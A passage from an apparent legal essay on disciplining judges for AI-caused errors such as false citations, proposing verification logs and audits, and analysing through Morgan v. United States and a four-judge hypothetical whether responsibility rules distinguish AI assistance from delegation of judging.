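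The word "recklessly" will probably cause the most argument. It usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A judge who asks the clerk about AI, learns that a chatbot wrote ten paragraphs and signs anyway has done that, but one who never asks can say that nobody mentioned AI. The bill could therefore give judges a reason to know less about how their staff work. A commission could reply that, after the Wingate and Neals orders, failing to ask is reckless. Grassley has already called both judges' errors "obviously reckless", in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. But Neals had banned the tool and his intern had concealed using it, so it would be hard to prove that he was reckless about the AI itself. A commission would have a better case over how an unreviewed draft reached the docket.

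A negligence standard would avoid that problem, but it would cover a judge who skipped a single check as well as one who never asks. Recklessness makes sense as the standard for public misconduct findings, and negligence seems enough for private cautions and compulsory training.

### Proving what happened in chambers

A conduct body can identify a false citation, but to discipline the judge for neglect, it must also find out who wrote the passage, what the judge knew, and which checks were done or skipped. Most states require clear and convincing evidence for discipline, and the people who know the facts usually all work for the judge.

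Investigators have more power than a litigant does. Mississippi's lawyers could only ask Wingate for an explanation, and he refused. Under the rules of the Judicial Conference of the United States, refusing to cooperate with a federal misconduct investigation without good cause would itself be misconduct. A special committee could ask for draft histories, emails, the chatbot's logs and the record of who uploaded the order. It could also ask Wingate and Neals why parts of their letters match.

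Law clerks are the obvious witnesses to what happens in chambers, and they sometimes report misconduct. In May 2026 a Judicial Conference committee upheld a misconduct finding against a federal judge in a case that began with a clerk's report. According to Abusive Discretion, the clerk had alleged an affair with a law enforcement officer, including sexual activity in chambers, angry outbursts and a failure to mentor clerks. Another former clerk's complaint, about a magistrate judge's delays and behaviour, failed in 2025. Abusive Discretion reports that a special committee found many of the claims unsubstantiated or inconsistent with witness testimony and recordings. Conduct bodies can therefore investigate events inside chambers in some detail, but one person's account may not be enough.

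Clerks have less reason to report AI errors than abuse. They are usually the victims of the abuse they report, but reporting a hallucination may mean admitting that they introduced it. Clerks also depend on judges for references. The clerk who used Perplexity in Mississippi had already faced some kind of action from Judge Wingate by October 2025, and would have little to gain by telling investigators that the judge hadn't read the draft.

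Judges can also blame staff who are in no position to answer publicly. Grassley objected to this when he said that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He was right that the judge must answer for the order even if staff made the error. But the sanction should depend partly on how the error happened, because a judge whom an intern deceived is less culpable than one who told the intern to skip the checks. Without records, a conduct body may not be able to tell which happened.

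### Complaints as pressure

If conduct bodies can punish judges for AI errors, people who mainly dislike the judges' decisions will file complaints. The US Justice Department filed two prominent complaints against Washington judges in 2025. One accused Judge Ana Reyes of "hostile and egregious" misconduct in hearings on the ban on transgender troops, and a chief circuit judge dismissed it (Kunzelman, 2025, *Court official dismisses Justice Department's misconduct complaint against a federal judge*). The other, against Chief Judge James Boasberg, was partly about a comment he had made at a meeting of the Judicial Conference (Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit, *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*). James Fitzpatrick filed another complaint about that comment and about Boasberg's handling of a case involving the department, according to a separate order of the same council. Neither judge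 was accused of misusing AI, but a government willing to complain about a remark at a meeting would presumably also complain about a false citation.

Lawyers may have a more personal motive. In a 2026 matter in the Eleventh Circuit, a judge had found that a lawyer broke Rule 11 by filing a brief with flawed citations. The lawyer had to notify her existing clients and, for five years, file a copy of the ruling in her other cases in that district. She then accused the judge of creating an appearance of bias and coercion. If judges could be disciplined for citation errors, a lawyer in her position might search the judge's old orders for one.

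AI makes that search easy. Suppose an advocacy group runs 500 of a judge's orders through a citation checker. Even if only 1% contain a false citation, the group will have five orders to complain about. The campaign could be unfair even if every complaint is accurate, because the group can leave alone the judges it agrees with, whose records may be no better.

The merits exclusion is a good defence against complaints like the one over Boasberg's handling of a case, but it is less helpful against a complaint that identifies five real hallucinations. Requiring that a false authority be material, as Hinchey's bill does, would remove some of the trivial complaints. Conduct bodies should also find out how often other judges make the same mistake before treating one judge's error rate as evidence of neglect.

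Protecting judges too much is also risky. Chief judges investigate their own colleagues, and one who dismisses every complaint about AI as merits-related would invite Congress to step in. Grassley has already warned that if the judiciary did not fix the problem, Congress would use its own powers to protect litigants. That would give politicians more influence over judges than they have now.

### The English division of work

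In England and Wales, the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office handles complaints about the personal conduct of most court judges. Complaints about a tribunal judge such as McNall go to the president of his chamber. The office does not investigate complaints about decisions or case management, so an English litigant faces much the same obstacle as the librarian in Jackson. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, and the Lady Chief Justice jointly decide on sanctions, which range from formal advice, through a formal warning and a reprimand, to removal. Removing a senior judge requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

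English judges have been sanctioned for long delays in producing judgments, so the exclusion does not cover all of a judge's casework. A judge who ignored the instruction to read the underlying documents might also be open to sanction. That instruction is not in statute, but the office could use it as evidence of what a conscientious judge ought to do. The October 2026 position statement makes this easier because it requires the responsible judge to approve every AI output used in judicial work, and a judge who had plainly not done so could hardly say that the requirement had not been explained.

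The graduated sanctions also suit the problem fairly well. Formal advice is a proportionate response to a judge's first careless order, and the judge stays in office. A minister shares the decision, which is a concern when the government is a party to the case with the false citation. The requirement that the Lady Chief Justice agree to any sanction offers some protection.

### Making the duty enforceable

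Conduct bodies could enforce a duty to verify much more easily if judges had to keep a log of who checked each citation and factual finding. Investigators now have to reconstruct what a judge knew. With a compulsory log, they could start by checking only whether it exists. A missing log is simple to prove without deciding whether the order was legally right, so the judge would have little scope to invoke the merits exclusion. Courts would have to adopt the requirement as a binding rule, because a commission can't easily punish a judge for ignoring a suggestion.

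A log could be false, but random audits would help detect this. Suppose a judge issues 200 orders a year, and a reviewer picks four at random and compares each log with the sources. If chambers had skipped the checks in half the orders, the chance that the audit would include none of those orders is about 6%. That chance rises to about 80% if chambers had skipped the checks in only one order in twenty. The audit is therefore better at finding bad habits than isolated lapses, and the disciplinary cases suggest that a conduct body should concentrate on bad habits.

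Parties should not have access to the logs in ordinary cases, because losing parties would ask for them routinely. A conduct body could inspect them in confidence after a credible complaint. The entries should leave out the judge's provisional views about the case.

The response could then depend on what investigators find:

| What the investigation shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The judge read a real case and misunderstood it | No discipline; the losing party can appeal |
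| One false citation got past a recorded check, and the judge corrected the order openly | No discipline; chambers improves the check |
| An order left chambers with no record of any check | Private caution, training and a period of audits |
| Unchecked orders continued after a caution | Public reprimand; no new cases for a set period |
| The judge falsified a log or misled investigators | Public discipline even for a first offence, and removal proceedings where the law allows them |

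A judge should receive credit for prompt correction only if he or she tells the parties which passages were false, explains how they got there as far as the judge knows, and keeps the original available with a clear notice that it has been replaced. If withdrawing an order were enough, a judge could get credit for removing the evidence. Under these conditions, Judge Neals would have received some credit in 2025 for withdrawing his opinion promptly, and Judge Wingate would have received very little before his October letter.

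Judges who report their own errors should be treated more leniently than those who wait for opposing counsel to find them. Otherwise, a judge who discovers an invented case in last month's order has good reason to keep quiet. Under the reporting rule, a judge who reports and fully corrects a first error could receive nothing worse than private advice, unless the judge acted deliberately or someone suffered serious harm. Aviation regulators have used confidential incident reporting for decades on similar reasoning, since people are more willing to describe a mistake when doing so won't end their career.

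Records of checks would also protect careful judges from some of the pressure from complaints. A judge facing five accurate allegations from an advocacy group could use them to show the conduct body that 495 other orders were properly checked and that the five were honest mistakes. At present, the judge could only say that chambers normally checks its citations.

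## Whether a responsibility rule separates assistance from delegation

A log of checks can show that somebody opened *Marsh* and read Ms Reyes's bank statements, but it can't show who decided that she should lose her home. Courts that issue AI guidance want a judge to make that decision. The responsibility clause doesn't by itself show that the judge did, because a judge can sign an order and answer for it even if the AI in effect decided the case.

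Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A judge is responsible for everything issued in the judge's name.
2. Whoever is responsible for a decision is the person who made it.
3. If the judge made the decision, any AI involved only assisted.
4. Therefore, where a responsibility clause applies, AI only ever assists.

A court can make a judge responsible for AI-assisted work by adopting a rule that says so, much as the law can make a company liable for a crash caused by its delivery driver. But being responsible for a decision doesn't mean having made it. Judge Wingate was responsible for an order naming 11 plaintiffs who had never sued, though he presumably didn't decide to add them.

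The argument seems to work only because "responsible" changes its meaning halfway through. If the word means that the decision must be the judge's own, as it does when Felsky and Eltis call a judge's responsibility "exclusive", then the responsible person is almost by definition the one who decides. But the opening claim then only requires judges to make their own decisions, and they can disobey that requirement.

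AI can do more than assist even when the judge decides the outcome, because a judgment contains many smaller choices. Suppose a judge decides that Reyes must leave her home and asks a chatbot to write the order. The chatbot adds that she has 14 days to move out, and the judge signs without thinking about the date, which leaves the choice of the deadline to the chatbot.

New York and the Canadian guidelines ban delegation as well as assigning responsibility, and the ban would be unnecessary if a responsibility clause already made delegation impossible. Existing guidance seems to treat the two as separate matters. In its letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts lists accountability separately from the caution against delegating core judicial functions. The federal guidance also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which approved AI tools may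 be used, which would have little point if accountability already limited AI to assistance.

### Four judges, one order

Suppose four judges receive identical copies of Reyes's file. This time, an AI tool has produced a correct draft, which takes into account that the landlord returned the payment, applies the 2022 decision and finds for the landlord.

Judge Abbott signs the draft unread. Judge Boyle looks up every citation, finds that each case is real and accurately described, and signs without opening the case file. Judge Castro reads the evidence and both sides' arguments, then the draft, and accepts its reasoning. Judge Dunn reads the file without ever seeing that draft, decides that the landlord wins and why, and asks the AI to put his reasons into clear prose. The AI happens to produce the same text, which he reads and signs.

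Reyes now has four identically worded orders. Each judge is fully answerable, an appeal against any of the orders would fail, and a citation checker would find no errors in them. Boyle has done much of what the duty to verify requires, but she knows no more than Abbott about whether Reyes should be evicted.

The difference appears if the draft changes while the file stays the same. If the judges receive a well-written draft in Reyes's favour, with real citations but a false account of the payment, Abbott will sign it, and so will Boyle, because the mistake is in the facts. Castro has seen the bank statement, so she will probably notice that the landlord sent the money back. Dunn had decided against Reyes before using the AI, so he will notice that the draft contradicts his decision. Abbott's and Boyle's orders therefore depend on what the AI happened to write, while Castro's and Dunn's depend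 on their own assessment of the case, which makes the AI's contribution to their orders assistance.

Castro's case is the hardest of the four to classify. A good draft might change her mind, which is acceptable because lawyers write briefs for the same purpose. It becomes delegation if she adopts the draft's conclusion without testing it against the evidence and the other side's arguments. Observers, and perhaps even Castro herself, may not be able to tell which has happened.

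A court could measure how many judges follow whatever draft they are given. It could give 200 judges the file from a closed case, half with an AI draft for the landlord and half with an equally polished one for the tenant. Suppose 80 of the first hundred find for the landlord, but only 30 of the second hundred do. If no judge rejects a draft out of contrariness, about half of the judges would have followed whichever draft they received. Some may have weighed the reasons and found them convincing, but the drafts can't both be right, so the court would know that its judges were too easy to convince. Repeating the experiment with drafts by law clerks would show whether AI makes this worse.

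### The Secretary and the stockyards

American courts faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when government staff wrote the drafts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) arose from an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped what firms at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. The firms brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or arguments and knew about the case only from private conversations with his employees.

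The Secretary's order recited his "careful consideration of the entire record". Chief Justice Hughes (1936), writing for the Court, refused to treat such a recital as conclusive, because that would let an official avoid the law "by mere assertion". The same objection applies to a judge's signature under a responsibility clause, which shows who will answer for the order but is weak evidence that the judge considered the case.

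The decision established the rule that "the one who decides must hear", and hearing can include reading. Assistants could still sift and analyse the evidence, but the order was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the Secretary could hand the whole job to an assistant, but thought that the assistant would then have to make the order too. On that principle, the person who signs an order must have weighed the case, so Abbott's order fails.

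The firms then got the chance to prove what had happened, and the Secretary testified candidly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) recounts that the record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary had dipped into it "to get its drift" and had read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home. He accepted the 180 findings his staff had prepared, apart from changes to a few rates, and described the order as his "own independent reactions" to them.

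The government took his changes to three of the most important rates as evidence of independent judgment. The firms replied that he could have filled in an entirely blank schedule without weighing any evidence. They had a point, since a judge may edit a chatbot's draft heavily and still accept its account of who did what, or may examine every line and change nothing.

The Court struck down the order because the staff who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the firms did not see the findings until they received the order. It did not rule on whether the Secretary had thought hard enough. It assumed that he understood the evidence and said it was not a court's job to probe his mental processes. A month later, when the justices refused a rehearing, they gave a stricter account, saying that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of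 the evidence. Under that account, reacting to somebody else's findings is not enough, so a judge who reads only an AI draft and the losing side's brief may also fall short.

When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time, *United States v. Morgan* (1941) held that the firms should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record or consulted his subordinates. The official making the decision still had to consider the evidence, but people affected by an order had lost the most direct way to show that he hadn't.

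These cases concern a government official and a particular statute, so they don't bind judges who use chatbots. But the Court based the official's duty on what it expected of judges. *Horsman Dolls, Inc. v. New Jersey Unemployment Compensation Commission* describes the duty in *Morgan* as "akin to that of a judge" and applies the same distinction to a state commission, which could get help from assistants but could not let a referee exercise any power of decision.

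### Four possible tests

If being responsible doesn't distinguish Abbott from Dunn, a court needs some other test of whether a judge has delegated. The four likeliest candidates give different answers for the four judges:

| Judge | Read the evidence and arguments? | Reached a view before seeing a draft? | Able to defend the reasons? | Ready to reject a wrong draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | No | No | No | No |
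| Boyle | No | No | Only the citations | Only if a citation is wrong |
| Castro | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Dunn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reading is the easiest of these to put in a rule. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires judges to read the underlying documents, and that requirement covers Abbott and Boyle. But a judge can read the whole file and then do whatever the chatbot recommends, which is why the *Morgan* rule required the official to "consider and appraise" the evidence.

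A reading rule is hard to follow in long cases. At two minutes a page, the Secretary's 11,000 pages would have taken more than nine working weeks to read, so judges in cases of that size have to let somebody select what they read. The stockyard firms' lawyers suggested letting staff analyse the evidence but requiring them, where it supported two conclusions, to present both fairly and leave the choice to the Secretary. That limit is sensible, and it would also be a good standard for an AI summary. A summary for Reyes's judge could report that money arrived on 3 May and went back on 5 May, but not that the landlord "accepted" it, because the judge has to decide that.

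Green thinks it can help judges to reach a view before seeing a draft, but as a definition of judging this is too strict because it would rule out Castro. Appeal judges often read a clerk's memorandum before making up their minds, and few people would say that the clerk decided the appeal. The definition is also too easy to satisfy, because a judge who glances at the file and thinks "the tenant probably loses" has reached a view. Noting a provisional view is a good habit, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding well.

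The ability to defend the reasons is a better guide to what a judge understood. If someone asked Boyle why the landlord's acceptance of late rent in *Marsh* doesn't help Reyes, she would have to look for the answer in the order. But a clever person can learn to defend almost anything. Abbott could read the order the night before an inquiry and give a fluent account of it, as a lawyer does for a client. It would be harder for Abbott to say what Reyes's best argument was and which fact would have changed the result, if the draft left those answers out.

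Someone also has to ask the questions. After *United States v. Morgan*, a losing party is unlikely to be allowed to ask them, and a conduct body will rarely hear about the case. A clerk could ask them in chambers before the judge signs, which takes five minutes and keeps the judge's deliberations within chambers.

Readiness to reject the draft comes closest to distinguishing the four judges, because it concerns what they would have done with a wrong one. A judge must be able to reject the draft in practice, as Birss was with ChatGPT's paragraph. A judge with 30 orders due on Friday may sincerely intend to reject bad drafts but have no time to write a replacement.

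A judge's record of rejecting AI drafts offers some evidence of whether the judge is checking them. If an AI tool proposes the wrong result in 5% of cases, a judge who receives 200 drafts should see about ten wrong ones, and a judge who has never rejected a draft has almost certainly signed some of them. But a court can draw that inference only if it knows the tool's error rate, and it still won't know which orders were wrong.

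The most defensible test is whether the judge weighed the evidence and both sides' arguments well enough that they would probably have rejected a draft with the wrong result. It is evidence of this if the judge formed a provisional view early and answered a clerk's questions well.

### Control without judging

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test for machines that act on people's behalf. They started from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many people agreed that humans must keep "meaningful" control but not on what that meant. The test has two conditions. Under "tracking", the system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who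 designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and recognised their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Under the tracing condition, a responsibility clause is incomplete because it may make Abbott recognise that he is responsible, but it doesn't teach him what the tool gets wrong. In New York, the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) separately recommends that judges know enough about AI tools to "competently evaluate and supervise their use".

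But Abbott might meet both conditions if the tool were good enough. Suppose it reads bank statements reliably, so that the order would have favored Reyes if the landlord had kept the money. The order then depends on the right facts, although Abbott doesn't know them. Suppose also that he has studied the tool's test results and accepts the blame for its mistakes. He and the court might then have meaningful control over the system, but he still wouldn't have judged Reyes's case.

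The philosophers' account has to cover machines that act when nobody is there to approve each step, so it is reasonable that a self-driving car can count as under meaningful human control without a person choosing when to brake. Litigants are usually entitled to more than a well-controlled system, because the law gives the decision to a particular judge. Tracking and tracing would be sensible requirements if a legislature let software decide small claims, but meeting them can't establish that a judge decided a case that the law reserves for judges.

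### Can a judge hand over the writing?

New York's position is the neatest attempt at a dividing line. Williams summarises it as a rule that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Under that rule, Castro's conduct would be acceptable because she left the writing to the AI and did the judging herself.

The committee's own wording is stricter. It lets judges use approved tools for "assistance with drafting or editing" but doesn't describe drafting as something they may delegate, and it says the assistance must not "obscure or usurp the judge's authorship or legal analysis". Castro agreed with the legal analysis in her order, but the AI produced it, so she might be in breach. Dunn is safer because he supplied the analysis. The committee describes these statements as considerations and recommendations, not formal guidelines, so neither judge could be sure whether they were in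 breach.

New York's approved tools narrow the permission in practice. The initial list included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, general-purpose products of a kind the court system considers unsuitable for legal writing.

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence also cites an older rule that a New York judge may consult a disinterested legal expert only after telling the parties who the expert is, giving them a copy of any written advice, and allowing them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The committee doesn't say that a chatbot counts as an expert. If a chatbot did count, Castro would have to show the draft to Reyes and the landlord before signing. In the 1938 *Morgan* decision, the order failed because the losing side had no chance to answer the draft. Courts can check whether the parties saw a document much more easily than what a judge was thinking.

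A deeper objection is that drafting is hard to separate from judging, because people often find out whether they believe an argument by trying to write it down. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when the decision collapses at this stage. Suppose Dunn has decided that the landlord never accepted Reyes's May rent because he sent it back after two days. When Dunn tries to write this, he has to explain why two days was quick enough, so he goes back to the file and finds that the landlord kept her late payment in April. He may still decide against her, but he now has a serious argument to deal with. A chatbot asked to turn his conclusion into prose might write that the landlord returned the payment "promptly", and Dunn could read that sentence without seeing any difficulty.

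The wording of a judgment can also be a decision. If an appeals court writes that a landlord must return late rent "promptly", lawyers will argue about whether two weeks is prompt, whereas "within three days" sets a much stricter rule. A judge who leaves that choice to an AI tool has delegated part of the lawmaking, even if the right party won. The risk is smaller in an ordinary eviction order, which other courts rarely have to follow.

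The objection goes too far if it means that judges must compose every sentence. Some judges give a decision and its reasons aloud at the end of a hearing, from only a page of notes, and nobody doubts that they decided the case themselves. Others test the reasoning in a clerk's draft by discussing and revising it. Writing is one good way to find gaps in an argument, so a judge who does not write the opinion needs another way to find them.

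The Quebec courts' ban on AI-drafted reasoning resolves most of the difficulty. Dunn could comply by writing rough reasons for the AI to rephrase, and he would probably notice the April payment while writing them. Castro's order would break the ban. A somewhat looser rule would let a judge use an AI draft after writing a private note of the result, the main reason for it and the answer to the losing side's best point. The note might take ten minutes in Reyes's case. In a difficult appeal, a judge who can't write that note isn't ready to ask for a draft.

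### What the clause can still do

The best defence of the responsibility clause is that it gives judges a reason not to let assistance become delegation, and gives everyone else someone to hold accountable if it does, even though it doesn't define where one ends and the other begins. Many useful rules work this way. A law that makes directors sign a company's accounts doesn't define fraud, but it makes them less willing to sign figures they haven't examined, and investors know whom to sue.

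Research on accountability offers some support for the effect on motivation, though less for experienced judges than for newcomers. But answering for mistakes gives a judge a reason to avoid mistakes, which isn't always a reason to avoid delegation. Suppose a judge working alone would get ten out of 200 routine orders wrong, while an AI tool would get four wrong. A judge who worries only about answering for errors should sign the tool's drafts unread. Reading them might even add errors, if the judge overruled good drafts more often than bad ones.

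This problem is hard to see while AI tools are inconsistent, because a judge who doesn't read a draft also risks missing errors. As the tools improve, a responsibility clause alone could encourage judges to behave more like Abbott. If a court objects to unread orders even when they are correct, because it believes litigants are entitled to a judge's decision, it needs to tell judges so separately.

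A stronger argument for a responsibility rule is that it makes a particular person answerable for keeping assistance from becoming delegation, as *Morgan* illustrates. Congress had given the Secretary the power to fix rates, and the firms' lawyers argued that he had behaved as though it belonged to his whole department. If it had, they would have had little basis for complaining that one official never read the evidence. Because the law named him, they could ask what he personally had done. A responsibility clause likewise prevents a court from answering Reyes by saying "the system" considered her case.

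The firms won in 1936 because the law required a hearing, which the Court took to mean that the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself. If the statute had said only that he was responsible for the rates, he could have accepted responsibility without reading the record.

Courts could add the missing duty in a sentence next to the clause, requiring the judge to weigh the evidence and both sides' arguments personally before adopting any draft. Abbott and Boyle would plainly be in breach. Each order could also include a short statement that the judge had met this duty. Hughes's warning about mere assertion would still apply, so the statement couldn't be conclusive. But Abbott would have to sign a false statement, and a conduct body could discipline him for that without deciding whether Reyes should have kept her home.
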